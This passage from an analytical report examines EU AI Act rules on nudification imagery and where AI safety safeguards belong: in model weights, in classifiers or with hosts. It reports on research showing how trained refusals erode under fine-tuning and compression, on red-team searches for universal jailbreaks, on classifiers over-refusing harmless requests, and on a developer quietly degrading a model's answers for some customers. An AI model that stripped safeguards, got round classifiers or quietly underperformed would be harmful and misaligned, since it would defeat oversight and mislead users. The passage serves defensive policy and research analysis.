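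Article 5 is also worded more strictly than recital 12. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If an image service receives 100,000 attempts a year to undress real people and its filters stop 99.9% of them, 100 still get through. That might be sufficient under the recital, but the people in those 100 images could reasonably argue that the filters do not reliably prevent the material. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the softer wording alone.

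Showing that a safeguard against child abuse material works is legally difficult, because testers have to try to produce the material. Recital 13 allows for such testing where national law recognises a defence for it. A cloud provider that tests in several member states would have to check the law in each.

### Control and open release

Under Recital 12, providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a platform or web interface, could also include ways to track and report misuse among their measures, within the limits of privacy law. Some Claude customers have zero data retention, which limits such tracking. A provider that stores no prompts or images can still act on a victim's complaint, but it can hardly track a user who repeatedly makes such images.

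The allowance for open release is limited. When someone gets around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, so a reasonable correction might be to publish a safer version, withdraw the old one from its own page and warn the sites that carry it.

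That sentence of the recital is about correction. For prevention, the recital provides only that measures should be reasonable for the specific system, and it doesn't mention open release. The developer could have cleaned the training data before publishing, and would struggle to argue that openness excused it from doing so.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, and it is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. The draft adds to the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's other prohibited practices. DLA Piper (2025) describes those earlier guidelines as not binding. The draft may change after the consultation, so for now a company can more safely rely on the regulation and its recitals.

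### One image model in four settings

Suppose a developer trains an image model that can produce realistic nudes. The developer offers the model in its own chatbot and through a cloud's API. A software company builds a photo app on the model, and the developer later publishes the weights. Article 5 applies to AI systems, not to models, so the chatbot and the app are easier to judge than the API and the published weights.

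| Setting | Is there an AI system? | Who placed it on the market? | Whose safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot | Yes | Developer | The developer's, at every layer |
| Bare model on a cloud API | Unclear | If there is a system, whoever assembled and offers it, possibly the cloud | Those in the weights and those the host runs |
| App with a filter switched off | Yes | App maker | Whatever still works inside the app |
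| Downloaded weights | Probably not until someone builds one | Whoever builds a system and supplies it | Those in the weights and those the builder adds |

For its own chatbot, the developer is the provider of both the model and the system, and it has effective control. If users can repeatedly get fake nudes of real people from the chatbot, the developer cannot blame anyone else. It may choose between training and filters, but depending on a single filter that users can foreseeably get around would be risky.

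The Act can be read either way on whether a bare model offered through a cloud API is an AI system. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, and a hosted model that returns a picture for every prompt fits that wording. But under recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, and the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models count supply through an API as supply of a model.

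Whether a cloud counts as the provider of an AI system may depend on details of the service, such as a web page for trying out prompts. If the cloud runs the model and offers it with such a page under the name of its own service, it is arguably the system's provider. It would then risk a fine of 7% of turnover for missing safeguards, although it has no duties under the model rules when it only resells the model.

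If the API supplies only a model, selling it does not breach Article 5, and the ban first applies when a customer builds a system. This leaves a gap, because any programmer could send prompts to the API without building much. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, had asked for safeguards both in the underlying models and at the level of prompts. Lawmakers included training among the possible safeguards but still applied the ban only to systems. Given the size of the fine, the developer and the cloud provider would be wise to assume that the ban applies and agree in writing on who runs the filters.

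The photo app is a system, and the software company is its provider. If the company advertises the app for undressing people, the app fails the legal test because of its purpose. If the company sells a general photo editor and has switched off the cloud's filter without replacing it, the app fails for lack of safeguards, unless those remaining in the model's weights are adequate alone. Before the legal text was final, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that whoever removes a protection should be responsible for the result, instead of the provider of the underlying model.

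Switching off a filter is not always a breach. A hospital's imaging tool might need to show intimate parts, and the recital permits medical uses. If the tool's maker restricts access to clinical staff and keeps a log, those safeguards may be adequate for that system.

The cloud company may also be responsible if its API counts as a system. A filter that any customer can disable with one setting is a foreseeable weakness, and changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification. The company could let only approved customers disable the filter, and let no one disable it for child abuse material.

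Downloaded weights generate nothing until someone loads them into software. Alexandersson thinks it is far from obvious that distributing weights alone falls under the ban, although a finished system built from them can. If the developer publishes the weights with a ready-to-run program, the package looks more like a system, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover the practices in Article 5.

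The developer's position then depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove. If users can delete a separate filter in a minute, the developer should have foreseen that they would. Retraining the model on nude photographs is better evidence of significant technical modification, but the Act gives no measure of significance, and the one-third threshold for becoming a model's provider is far too high to serve as one. Hobbyists often share such changes as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. A LoRA made to undress people has an obvious purpose, but it is even less of a complete system than the model it modifies.

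A cloud that loads the same open weights onto its own servers and sells access can add filters and suspend accounts, which would be unreasonable to demand of the developer.

### Objections from both sides

"Reasonable and adequate" is vague for a rule with fines this large. The Act sets no numerical threshold for tolerable leakage, so a provider must choose its own before launch. Following harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity with the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not with Article 5, whose ban involves no conformity assessment. A provider may therefore learn that its filters were inadequate only when an authority investigates.

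The case for requiring only reasonable and adequate measures is that the alternatives are worse. A fixed list of filters would soon be out of date and would suit a chatbot better than a photo app. A ban on every system capable of producing the material would cover most image generators, because the ability to draw a body is hard to separate from the ability to draw a naked one. The European Union also relies on this wording to defend the ban as proportionate, since it limits what providers of general tools must do. The vagueness matters less for an image service with no safeguards, which is plainly in breach. The hard cases are companies that made a serious attempt and still let some material through. Final guidelines could help these companies most by stating how to test a safeguard and what failure rate is acceptable.

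Open-source developers have a different complaint. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann warned that nobody can guarantee that users won't bypass a safeguard, and that making a provider liable for every conceivable use would endanger open development. They proposed limiting liability to those who failed to put adequate safeguards in place. The final text largely does this, through the exception for significant technical modification and the allowance for open releases when correcting misuse.

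Köver goes further and reads the new rules to mean that deliberately removing an open model's safeguards counts as a new development, for which the person who removed them is liable. Article 5 does not say this explicitly. It follows fairly easily from the definition of a provider when the person supplies a finished app, but less easily when they only upload altered weights. A small developer that publishes a model with clean training data and a hard-to-remove filter is probably safe, but it can't be sure how "significant" will be interpreted.

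Others think the ban does too little to restrict open models. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 appeared in live manipulated images. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudifier beside a politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and to impose duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

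The audit's evidence supports the proposal on gateway pages better than the one on open weights. A page that only links to a nudifier generates nothing, so it is not an AI system and Article 5 does not cover it. The audit did not establish which models the nudifiers ran on, and a duty on developers would do little about weights already in circulation.

The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but better drafting would not solve the problem of enforcing it against these sites. They offer nudification deliberately, so no authority needs to decide whether their safeguards are adequate, but many such sites are small and offshore, with little to lose from a fine. The Commission has therefore also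 used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep nudifiers from reaching users.

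## Which safety properties have to be in the weights

Article 5 lets a provider choose between training and filters, as long as the system as a whole prevents the prohibited images. The choice is harder when several clouds sell the model, because retraining the weights is slow and a filter works only where a host runs it.

### Five tests

The most basic test is whether a property should hold for every user in every setting, because every customer gets the same weights. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which concerns a model whatever its application, from "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, such as the roads and speed limits for a self-driving car. Refusing to help build a bomb is an upstream property. How freely a chatbot should discuss drug doses depends on whether the user is a nurse or a teenager.

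A developer should also ask whether a single request contains enough evidence for a decision. The model and most filters process only the current conversation. They can recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe, but they can't verify the user's identity or see the hundreds of similar requests that the same attacker sent from other accounts.

When a model's weights are published, people can run it without a trusted host, and only the safeguards built into the weights are certain to be present. Claude can't currently be run this way, because every host is either Anthropic or a cloud under contract, but it could be if someone stole the weights.

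A downstream company also should not have sole control over a safeguard it could profit from removing. A shop might sell more if its chatbot misled customers about a competitor's prices, though it gains nothing if the chatbot explains how to make explosives.

Finally, some safeguards need correcting after release. To change the weights, a developer has to train the model further, evaluate it again and get every host to install the new version. Replacing a classifier is much quicker. In June, Anthropic responded to the Amazon researchers' report with a new classifier in under three weeks.

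The table applies these tests to eight properties. The answers are judgements, and different tests can support different answers for the same property.

| Property | Same for every user? | Can one request settle it? | What remains without a trusted host | Who might gain by removing it | Need for later correction | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of hazardous knowledge | Mostly, though some researchers need it | No decision needed | Nearly all of it | Some biology companies | Low | Weights |
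| Refusal of gravely harmful requests | Yes | Often | The refusals, unless further training weakens them | Few legitimate companies | High | Weights and classifiers |
| Honesty and not working against the user | Yes | Sometimes | The tendency, unless further training weakens it | A company that profits from misleading customers | Moderate | Weights |
| Age and identity checks | No | No | Nothing | A company that loses customers at sign-up | Moderate | Account or application |
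| Vetted access | No | No | Nothing | A reseller that earns money per request | High | Account, with classifiers set to match |
| Detection of misuse across many requests | No, patterns differ | No | Nothing | A host that sells privacy | High | Host's or customer's logs |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Nearly always | No, it depends on the application | Perhaps an honest answer if someone asks | A company that passes a chatbot off as staff | Low | Application, with training as a backup |
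| Machine-readable marking of output | Yes | No decision needed | Nothing | Anyone who passes output off as human work | Moderate | Serving software |

Age checks clearly belong in the application. A model might guess from a mention of homework that a user is 14, but it cannot check an identity document, and a wrong guess shuts out an adult. Training can determine only how the model responds once the application has supplied the user's age.

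The application maker is also mainly responsible for telling people that they are talking to an AI, because only it controls what they see or hear before the first answer. The bank, for example, could call its chatbot Emma and give it a photograph. A developer can train a model not to deny being an AI, but this helps only the customers who ask.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

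Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that developers put too much faith in training. They reasoned that whether an output does harm usually depends on its context, which the model lacks because an attacker can leave it out. They concluded that no amount of training could make a model refuse only the harmful requests.

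One of their examples is a phishing email, which reads like any other message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the model never receives it. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes phishing emails is to have it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

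Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, some of them far downstream, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They think a host can judge an account after hundreds of requests far more easily than a model can judge one request, partly because a real attack may by then have revealed what the requests were for.

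They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents or bias. They accept some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so training a model to refuse to generate it makes sense. They first listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, but refusing to write any emails is not.

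Whether an email is harmful depends on its context, but context is less decisive for the most dangerous subjects. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the only way to ensure a model wouldn't help bioterrorists was to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, after its tests found that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a safeguard against this kind of misuse would be blunt, but a blunt safeguard became easier to justify with a more capable model.

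The premise that the model lacks context is more accurate for a chatbot writing one email than for an AI agent running a whole phishing campaign. An agent that builds both the email and the fake login page has the malicious part in its context. Careful attackers can still keep the model from having that context by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces.

Moving the decision outside the model does not by itself supply the missing context. A classifier that reads the same prompt as the model has no more information about the sender. The argument therefore supports making the decision where more information is available, such as account records and logs, rather than using filters in general.

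### The argument for the weights

The opposing argument is that a safety property that must hold everywhere has to be in the weights. A model reaches users by many routes, and a filter protects only the routes where the host runs it. Some host will not run it, but the weights are the same on every route.

Whether some host will fail to run the filter depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model is open and popular, some host will. This has not happened with Claude, since Amazon and Google run classifiers alongside it, and Anthropic can refuse to supply a cloud that won't. When only a few clouds host a model, the developer can use contracts to put a safeguard on all of them almost as well as it could through training, at least until someone steals the weights or makes a mistake.

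The argument also assumes that what training puts into the weights stays there. This assumption needs evidence, because a cloud may compress the model and customers may fine-tune it.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some interventions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is the most defensible position, but it leaves open which interventions belong at which level. The answer depends largely on how well each kind of safeguard performs.

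### Leaving hazardous text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can stop a model from learning dangerous biology by removing the relevant text from its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training set. A small classifier could then screen the rest to determine which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

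O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. To correct for this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also ran a version in which the options were not shown side by side. In that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

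The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique applied after the main training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The Wikipedia result matters more for a bank that wants to fine-tune a model on its own correspondence.

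Filtering does not help when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its model never learned. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to use such text, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

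This weakness could be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of dual-use knowledge (useful for both good and harm). A leak of the weights would then do less damage, because the dangerous material would be in the access-controlled database instead.

The evidence comes from small, text-only models that were not competitive even with others of their size. These experiments cannot rule out that a larger model could work out the missing facts from related science it did learn. The questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a laboratory project.

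Filtering also does not suit every safety property. Two other research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that this sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. If they are right, a developer cannot make a model honest by deleting lies from its training data. Teaching models falsehoods about biology did not work either, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

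Later work tries to spare developers the choice between a model with unwanted knowledge and one without it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that confines this knowledge to a designated part of the weights during training, then deletes that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an older method that suppresses knowledge after training. The models tested were also small. If the method worked at full scale, a developer could keep the complete model for vetted users and send the clouds only the version without the unwanted knowledge.

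### Whether trained refusals last

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the explanation. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. This helps explain why refusals are a less durable safeguard than missing knowledge.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compressed four language models using six methods of storing the weights at lower precision, and tested the 66 resulting versions on four safety benchmarks. Some methods compressed a finished model and others included further training at low precision. Both kinds could weaken safety, and no method was consistently the best across models and levels of precision. A developer's test results for the original weights are therefore weak evidence about a version that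 a cloud has compressed.

A cloud provider can repeat the developer's refusal tests on the compressed model, but it needs many prompts to detect rare failures. Suppose it sends 300 forbidden prompts and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of that result. The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million such prompts.

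O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary fine-tuning, with no bad intent, weakened a model's safeguards. Researchers have also repeatedly found that someone with the weights can deliberately remove trained refusals at little cost.

It is therefore much safer to assume that missing knowledge will last through fine-tuning than to assume that refusals will. A cloud that offers fine-tuning should run the refusal tests on each customised version before serving it. It should also keep a separate classifier in front of each version, because fine-tuning the model does not change the classifier.

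### How well classifiers work

Anthropic published its main method for building such classifiers in early 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. They had a language model generate examples of both kinds, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as they were generated.

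Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version in search of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. None of them found one. An improved version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Both figures were high for a service with millions of users, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced them. The newer system judges each answer together with the question, which catches answers that look harmless alone. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, more compute-intensive classifier. The system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the second kind of classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It again showed strong protection against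 universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

Even at 0.05%, nearly all the requests the classifier refuses are harmless. If one request in 100,000 were seriously harmful (an invented figure), the classifier would refuse about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. At 0.38%, it would refuse about 380.

The savings make the system harder to hand to another company. Some of the newer checks are probes, which read the numbers inside the model as it runs, so only the company running the model can operate them. A probe is separate from the weights but must match them, so the developer may have to adjust it if a cloud compresses or fine-tunes the model.

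For Fable 5, Anthropic extended its classifiers to much more of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and they interrupted far more users. Anthropic reported at the June launch that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in brief testing, so one may still exist.

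In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. The number of biology questions handed to a less capable model dropped by about 85%. People can now ask about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards for users of its coding tool. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure improved accuracy alone.

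The biology update is good evidence for placing this kind of safeguard outside the weights. Anthropic corrected an overly broad rule two months after launch without retraining Fable 5. If the same caution had been trained into the model, every cloud would have needed new weights.

### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

Fable's extra safeguards are mainly classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has the same weights, but Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in it for organisations it has vetted. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the current versions, describes the same design. In Sun and colleagues' terms, Fable and Mythos are one model and at least two systems.

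The number of systems depends on who the customers are. A company that defends networks can apply for a version with looser cybersecurity safeguards, and a biologist can apply for one with looser biology safeguards and all the others in place. Anthropic could not offer this through a single set of trained refusals, because the weights don't record which customers have passed a check. Vetting supplies part of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model would lack.

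When one of Fable's classifiers stops a request on Anthropic's own services, an older Claude model answers and the user gets a notice. On Bedrock, according to AWS, a blocked request to Fable 5 returns a refusal code, which the customer's software has to handle. The response has the same status code as a successful one, and so does Google Cloud's response when its image classifier blocks a request. Software that checks only for errors would therefore treat a refusal as an answer.

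Because the two products have the same weights, comparing them gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is the most likely explanation, but scores also vary from run to run, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller.

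paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A design that hands risky requests to an older model therefore depends on the refusals trained into that model too.

Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 behaved deceptively or cooperated with misuse, and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. This reasoning is sound for honesty, and it applies to any cloud that runs the same weights unaltered. It does not apply to cyberattacks, where Fable's safety depends on classifiers that each host has to run. A cloud can rely on the developer's report for honesty, but it needs evidence about its own installation for other safety properties.

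The June launch included an exception. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's announcement of hidden measures against customers who use Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these customers less effective rather than hand their requests to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of parameters, or using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

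These measures fall between training and filtering, because they change how the model works but leave the main weights unchanged. Test results for Mythos would not describe the model that affected customers were using. The measures also show that putting honesty in the weights does not stop whoever runs the model from quietly making it less helpful. In this case, the company with a reason to do so was the developer rather than a downstream company.

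Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes Fable's safeguards as an overlay that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. The main consequence for the clouds is that a copy of Fable's weights is also a copy of Mythos's. If a cloud failed to apply the overlay, it would be selling Mythos to the public under Fable's name. Anyone who stole the weights from a cloud that sold only Fable would have Mythos.

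Every host should therefore protect the weights as it would protect Mythos, whichever product it sells. It should refuse to serve the model when the classifiers are not working, and prevent customers from turning them off without approval. Before it serves Mythos, it also has to know whom Anthropic has approved.

Anthropic's placement of these safeguards passes the five tests reasonably well. Vetted users need the abilities that Fable withholds, the rules have already needed correction several times, and every host is under contract. But the design depends heavily on those contracts. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which puts some protection in the weights, but a thief could fine-tune the model, and trained refusals hold up poorly against fine-tuning. A model that had never learned the most dangerous biology would be a better second line of defence, though it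 would be somewhat less useful to the scientists Anthropic wants to serve.

### Marking what a model writes

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older ones. Anthropic chose a method that works outside the weights, although the need to mark output for every user might seem a reason to put it there.

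Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a model writes "The weather today was cold and", the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey", and normally the choice is random. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they match it.

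A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a passage contains 20 places where two words were equally likely, and the key determines which one Claude picks. The chance that a person writing independently would match the key at all 20 is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If Claude had only corrected the grammar and made five such choices, the chance would be 1 in 32, so a match would prove little.

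The watermark is also sparse in facts and code, where usually only one word is right. Light editing probably leaves it detectable, but a complete rewrite removes it. A match indicates only that Claude was probably involved. For example, if a person had Claude translate their own essay, the translation would carry the watermark.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the company applies the watermark "at the model level", so it appears whichever product the text comes from. This is a little misleading, because the serving software makes the final choice of each word, not the weights. Raschka, an AI researcher, points out that the technique requires no retraining. Amazon and Google run Claude on their own systems, so they presumably have to use Anthropic's method of choosing words, with its key or a substitute.

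A host can also weaken the watermark by letting customers change the settings that control how the model picks words, such as temperature, which determines how often it picks less likely ones. Anthropic warns that changing these settings may make the watermark unreliable for several older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Bedrock prevents most such changes for Fable 5 by fixing the temperature at its normal value and allowing almost no variation in the other settings.

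Files can carry a different mark, a signed note in their metadata that records Claude's involvement. Claude adds the note only on platforms that offer its own file features. These include Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, but Anthropic does not list Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform among them. If a software company used Claude on Bedrock to write reports and made the PDFs with its own program, the text would contain a watermark, but the PDFs would have no signed note from Claude. The company may be the provider of its own system under Article 50, and Anthropic advises customers to assess separately what the article requires of them.

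Raschka also wondered why Anthropic watermarks text for everyone rather than only for users in the EU. Anthropic replies that it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark by region. A customer in Chicago can publish Claude's text in Paris, so the location of a request doesn't reliably show where people will read the answer.

For a model with published weights, this kind of marking is effectively voluntary, because whoever runs the weights chooses the software that picks the words and can use a version without the key.

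## What is lost between developer, cloud and deployer

A safeguard leaks when one company assumes that another supplies it and, on some route, nobody does. For example, a bank may believe that the cloud filters medical advice, while the cloud believes that the model doesn't need the filter and the developer tested the model with the filter on. If the cloud tells the bank that it runs no such filter, nothing has leaked, because the bank can add one or buy elsewhere.

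Safety can be lost in five ways. Hosts run the same model differently, consumer apps contain protections that the developer's interface lacks, clouds differ in features and settings, no company holds all the logs, and unofficial resellers sell access that no contract covers. Reports of accidents can also fail to reach the developer.

### The same name on different hosts

A customer who picks a model from a cloud's catalogue can't inspect the weights or the serving software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to detect a difference from the answers alone. The customer sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the host and to a copy of the model that it trusts, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. It then lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. In simplified form, the statistic is

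distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(trusted, host)

where S is the average number of matching positions between two answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose, with invented figures, that two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average and two of the host's answers also match at 12, but a trusted answer and a host's answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the host ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether 6 could be luck, the customer mixes the two piles of answers, deals them out again at random many times, and counts how often the distance comes out as large.

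In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a host offers a model) at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. If all 31 had used those weights, the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations would have produced one or two false alarms. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have.

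The test detects a difference but does not show whether it is harmful. A watermark, for example, can trigger it. But customers choose the prompts, so those concerned about safety could send ones the model should refuse. Claude's customers have no trusted copy of the weights, but they could compare Bedrock's outputs with those of Anthropic's own API, or a host's current outputs with its outputs from a month earlier.

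Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, ran a narrower check on other companies' hosting in autumn 2025. It sent each host the same requests and compared the results with those from its own API to see whether the model called tools at the right moments and in the right format. Some hosts did much worse than Moonshot. The test measured quality, so a host could have passed it without running any safety filters. Moonshot published the test so that hosts and customers could run it themselves. A developer could do the same with prompts that test refusals.

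A model sometimes works less well through the developer's own service than through a cloud. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, while the share on Bedrock peaked at 0.18%. The other two affected how Claude selected tokens on Anthropic's own service, and some people who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic's account, too, was about the quality of answers. Its regular evaluations had missed the faults, and privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read while they looked for the cause.

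A newer audit, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), examined open models offered as hosted services. It used records from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a measuring service that the researchers' own company runs and that listed 29 hosts. Hosts often charged close to the developer's price for a given model, but they differed more in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Li and colleagues say that safety wrappers may also vary between hosts, but they did not measure this.

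Li and colleagues found that software that chose a host for each request cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with buying directly from its developer. They caution that this doesn't prove the answers were equally good, and it doesn't prove the safety filters were either. If an application sends each message to whichever host is cheapest at that moment, two messages in the same conversation may pass through different filters, and the company that wrote the application may not know which ones.

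There is little evidence on whether Claude behaves differently on different clouds. Vertesia's *How Claude 4.5 Behaves on Different Clouds* describes an experiment in which the same agent categorised 1,087 documents. The agent covered all of them on AWS and 952 on Google's cloud. But the company ran the comparison only three times, and an agent can take a different path on every run. The team also used Claude on AWS as the judge, because they already thought AWS gave more thorough results. The experiment measured only thoroughness, and its result is a reason to run a proper test.

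None of these comparisons measured how often a host's version of a model fails to refuse a dangerous request. Differences in quality are still a warning sign because some of their causes, such as compression, can also weaken refusals.

### What the consumer app adds

Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, adds standing instructions and tools such as web search to the model. A company that buys the model through an API has to write its own instructions and switch on the tools it wants.

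The American midterm elections of November 2026 led to a dispute about this difference. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives interim results from testing seven chatbots and search tools with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

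Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes McQue's story for the American broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to the summary, Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers answered that they had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses internally and found them comparable.

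Outsiders can't tell how much the interface mattered without the figures from that comparison, but they can estimate how large its effect would have to be. Suppose half of Claude's answers came through the API (an invented share) and its web answers were wrong only 10% of the time, like ChatGPT's. The API answers would then have to be wrong about 57% of the time to give an overall error rate of one in three. Even a rough comparison should have revealed a gap that large, so the choice of interface probably doesn't explain most of Claude's errors, though it may explain some.

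Web search is the most likely missing safeguard, because without it a model can't know about a deadline that officials set after its training. Anthropic had tested two of its models with more than 600 variations of questions about the midterms, and they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Those rates don't measure accuracy. The testers counted about 1.57 million citations across all seven platforms, which suggests that search was on for much of their research.

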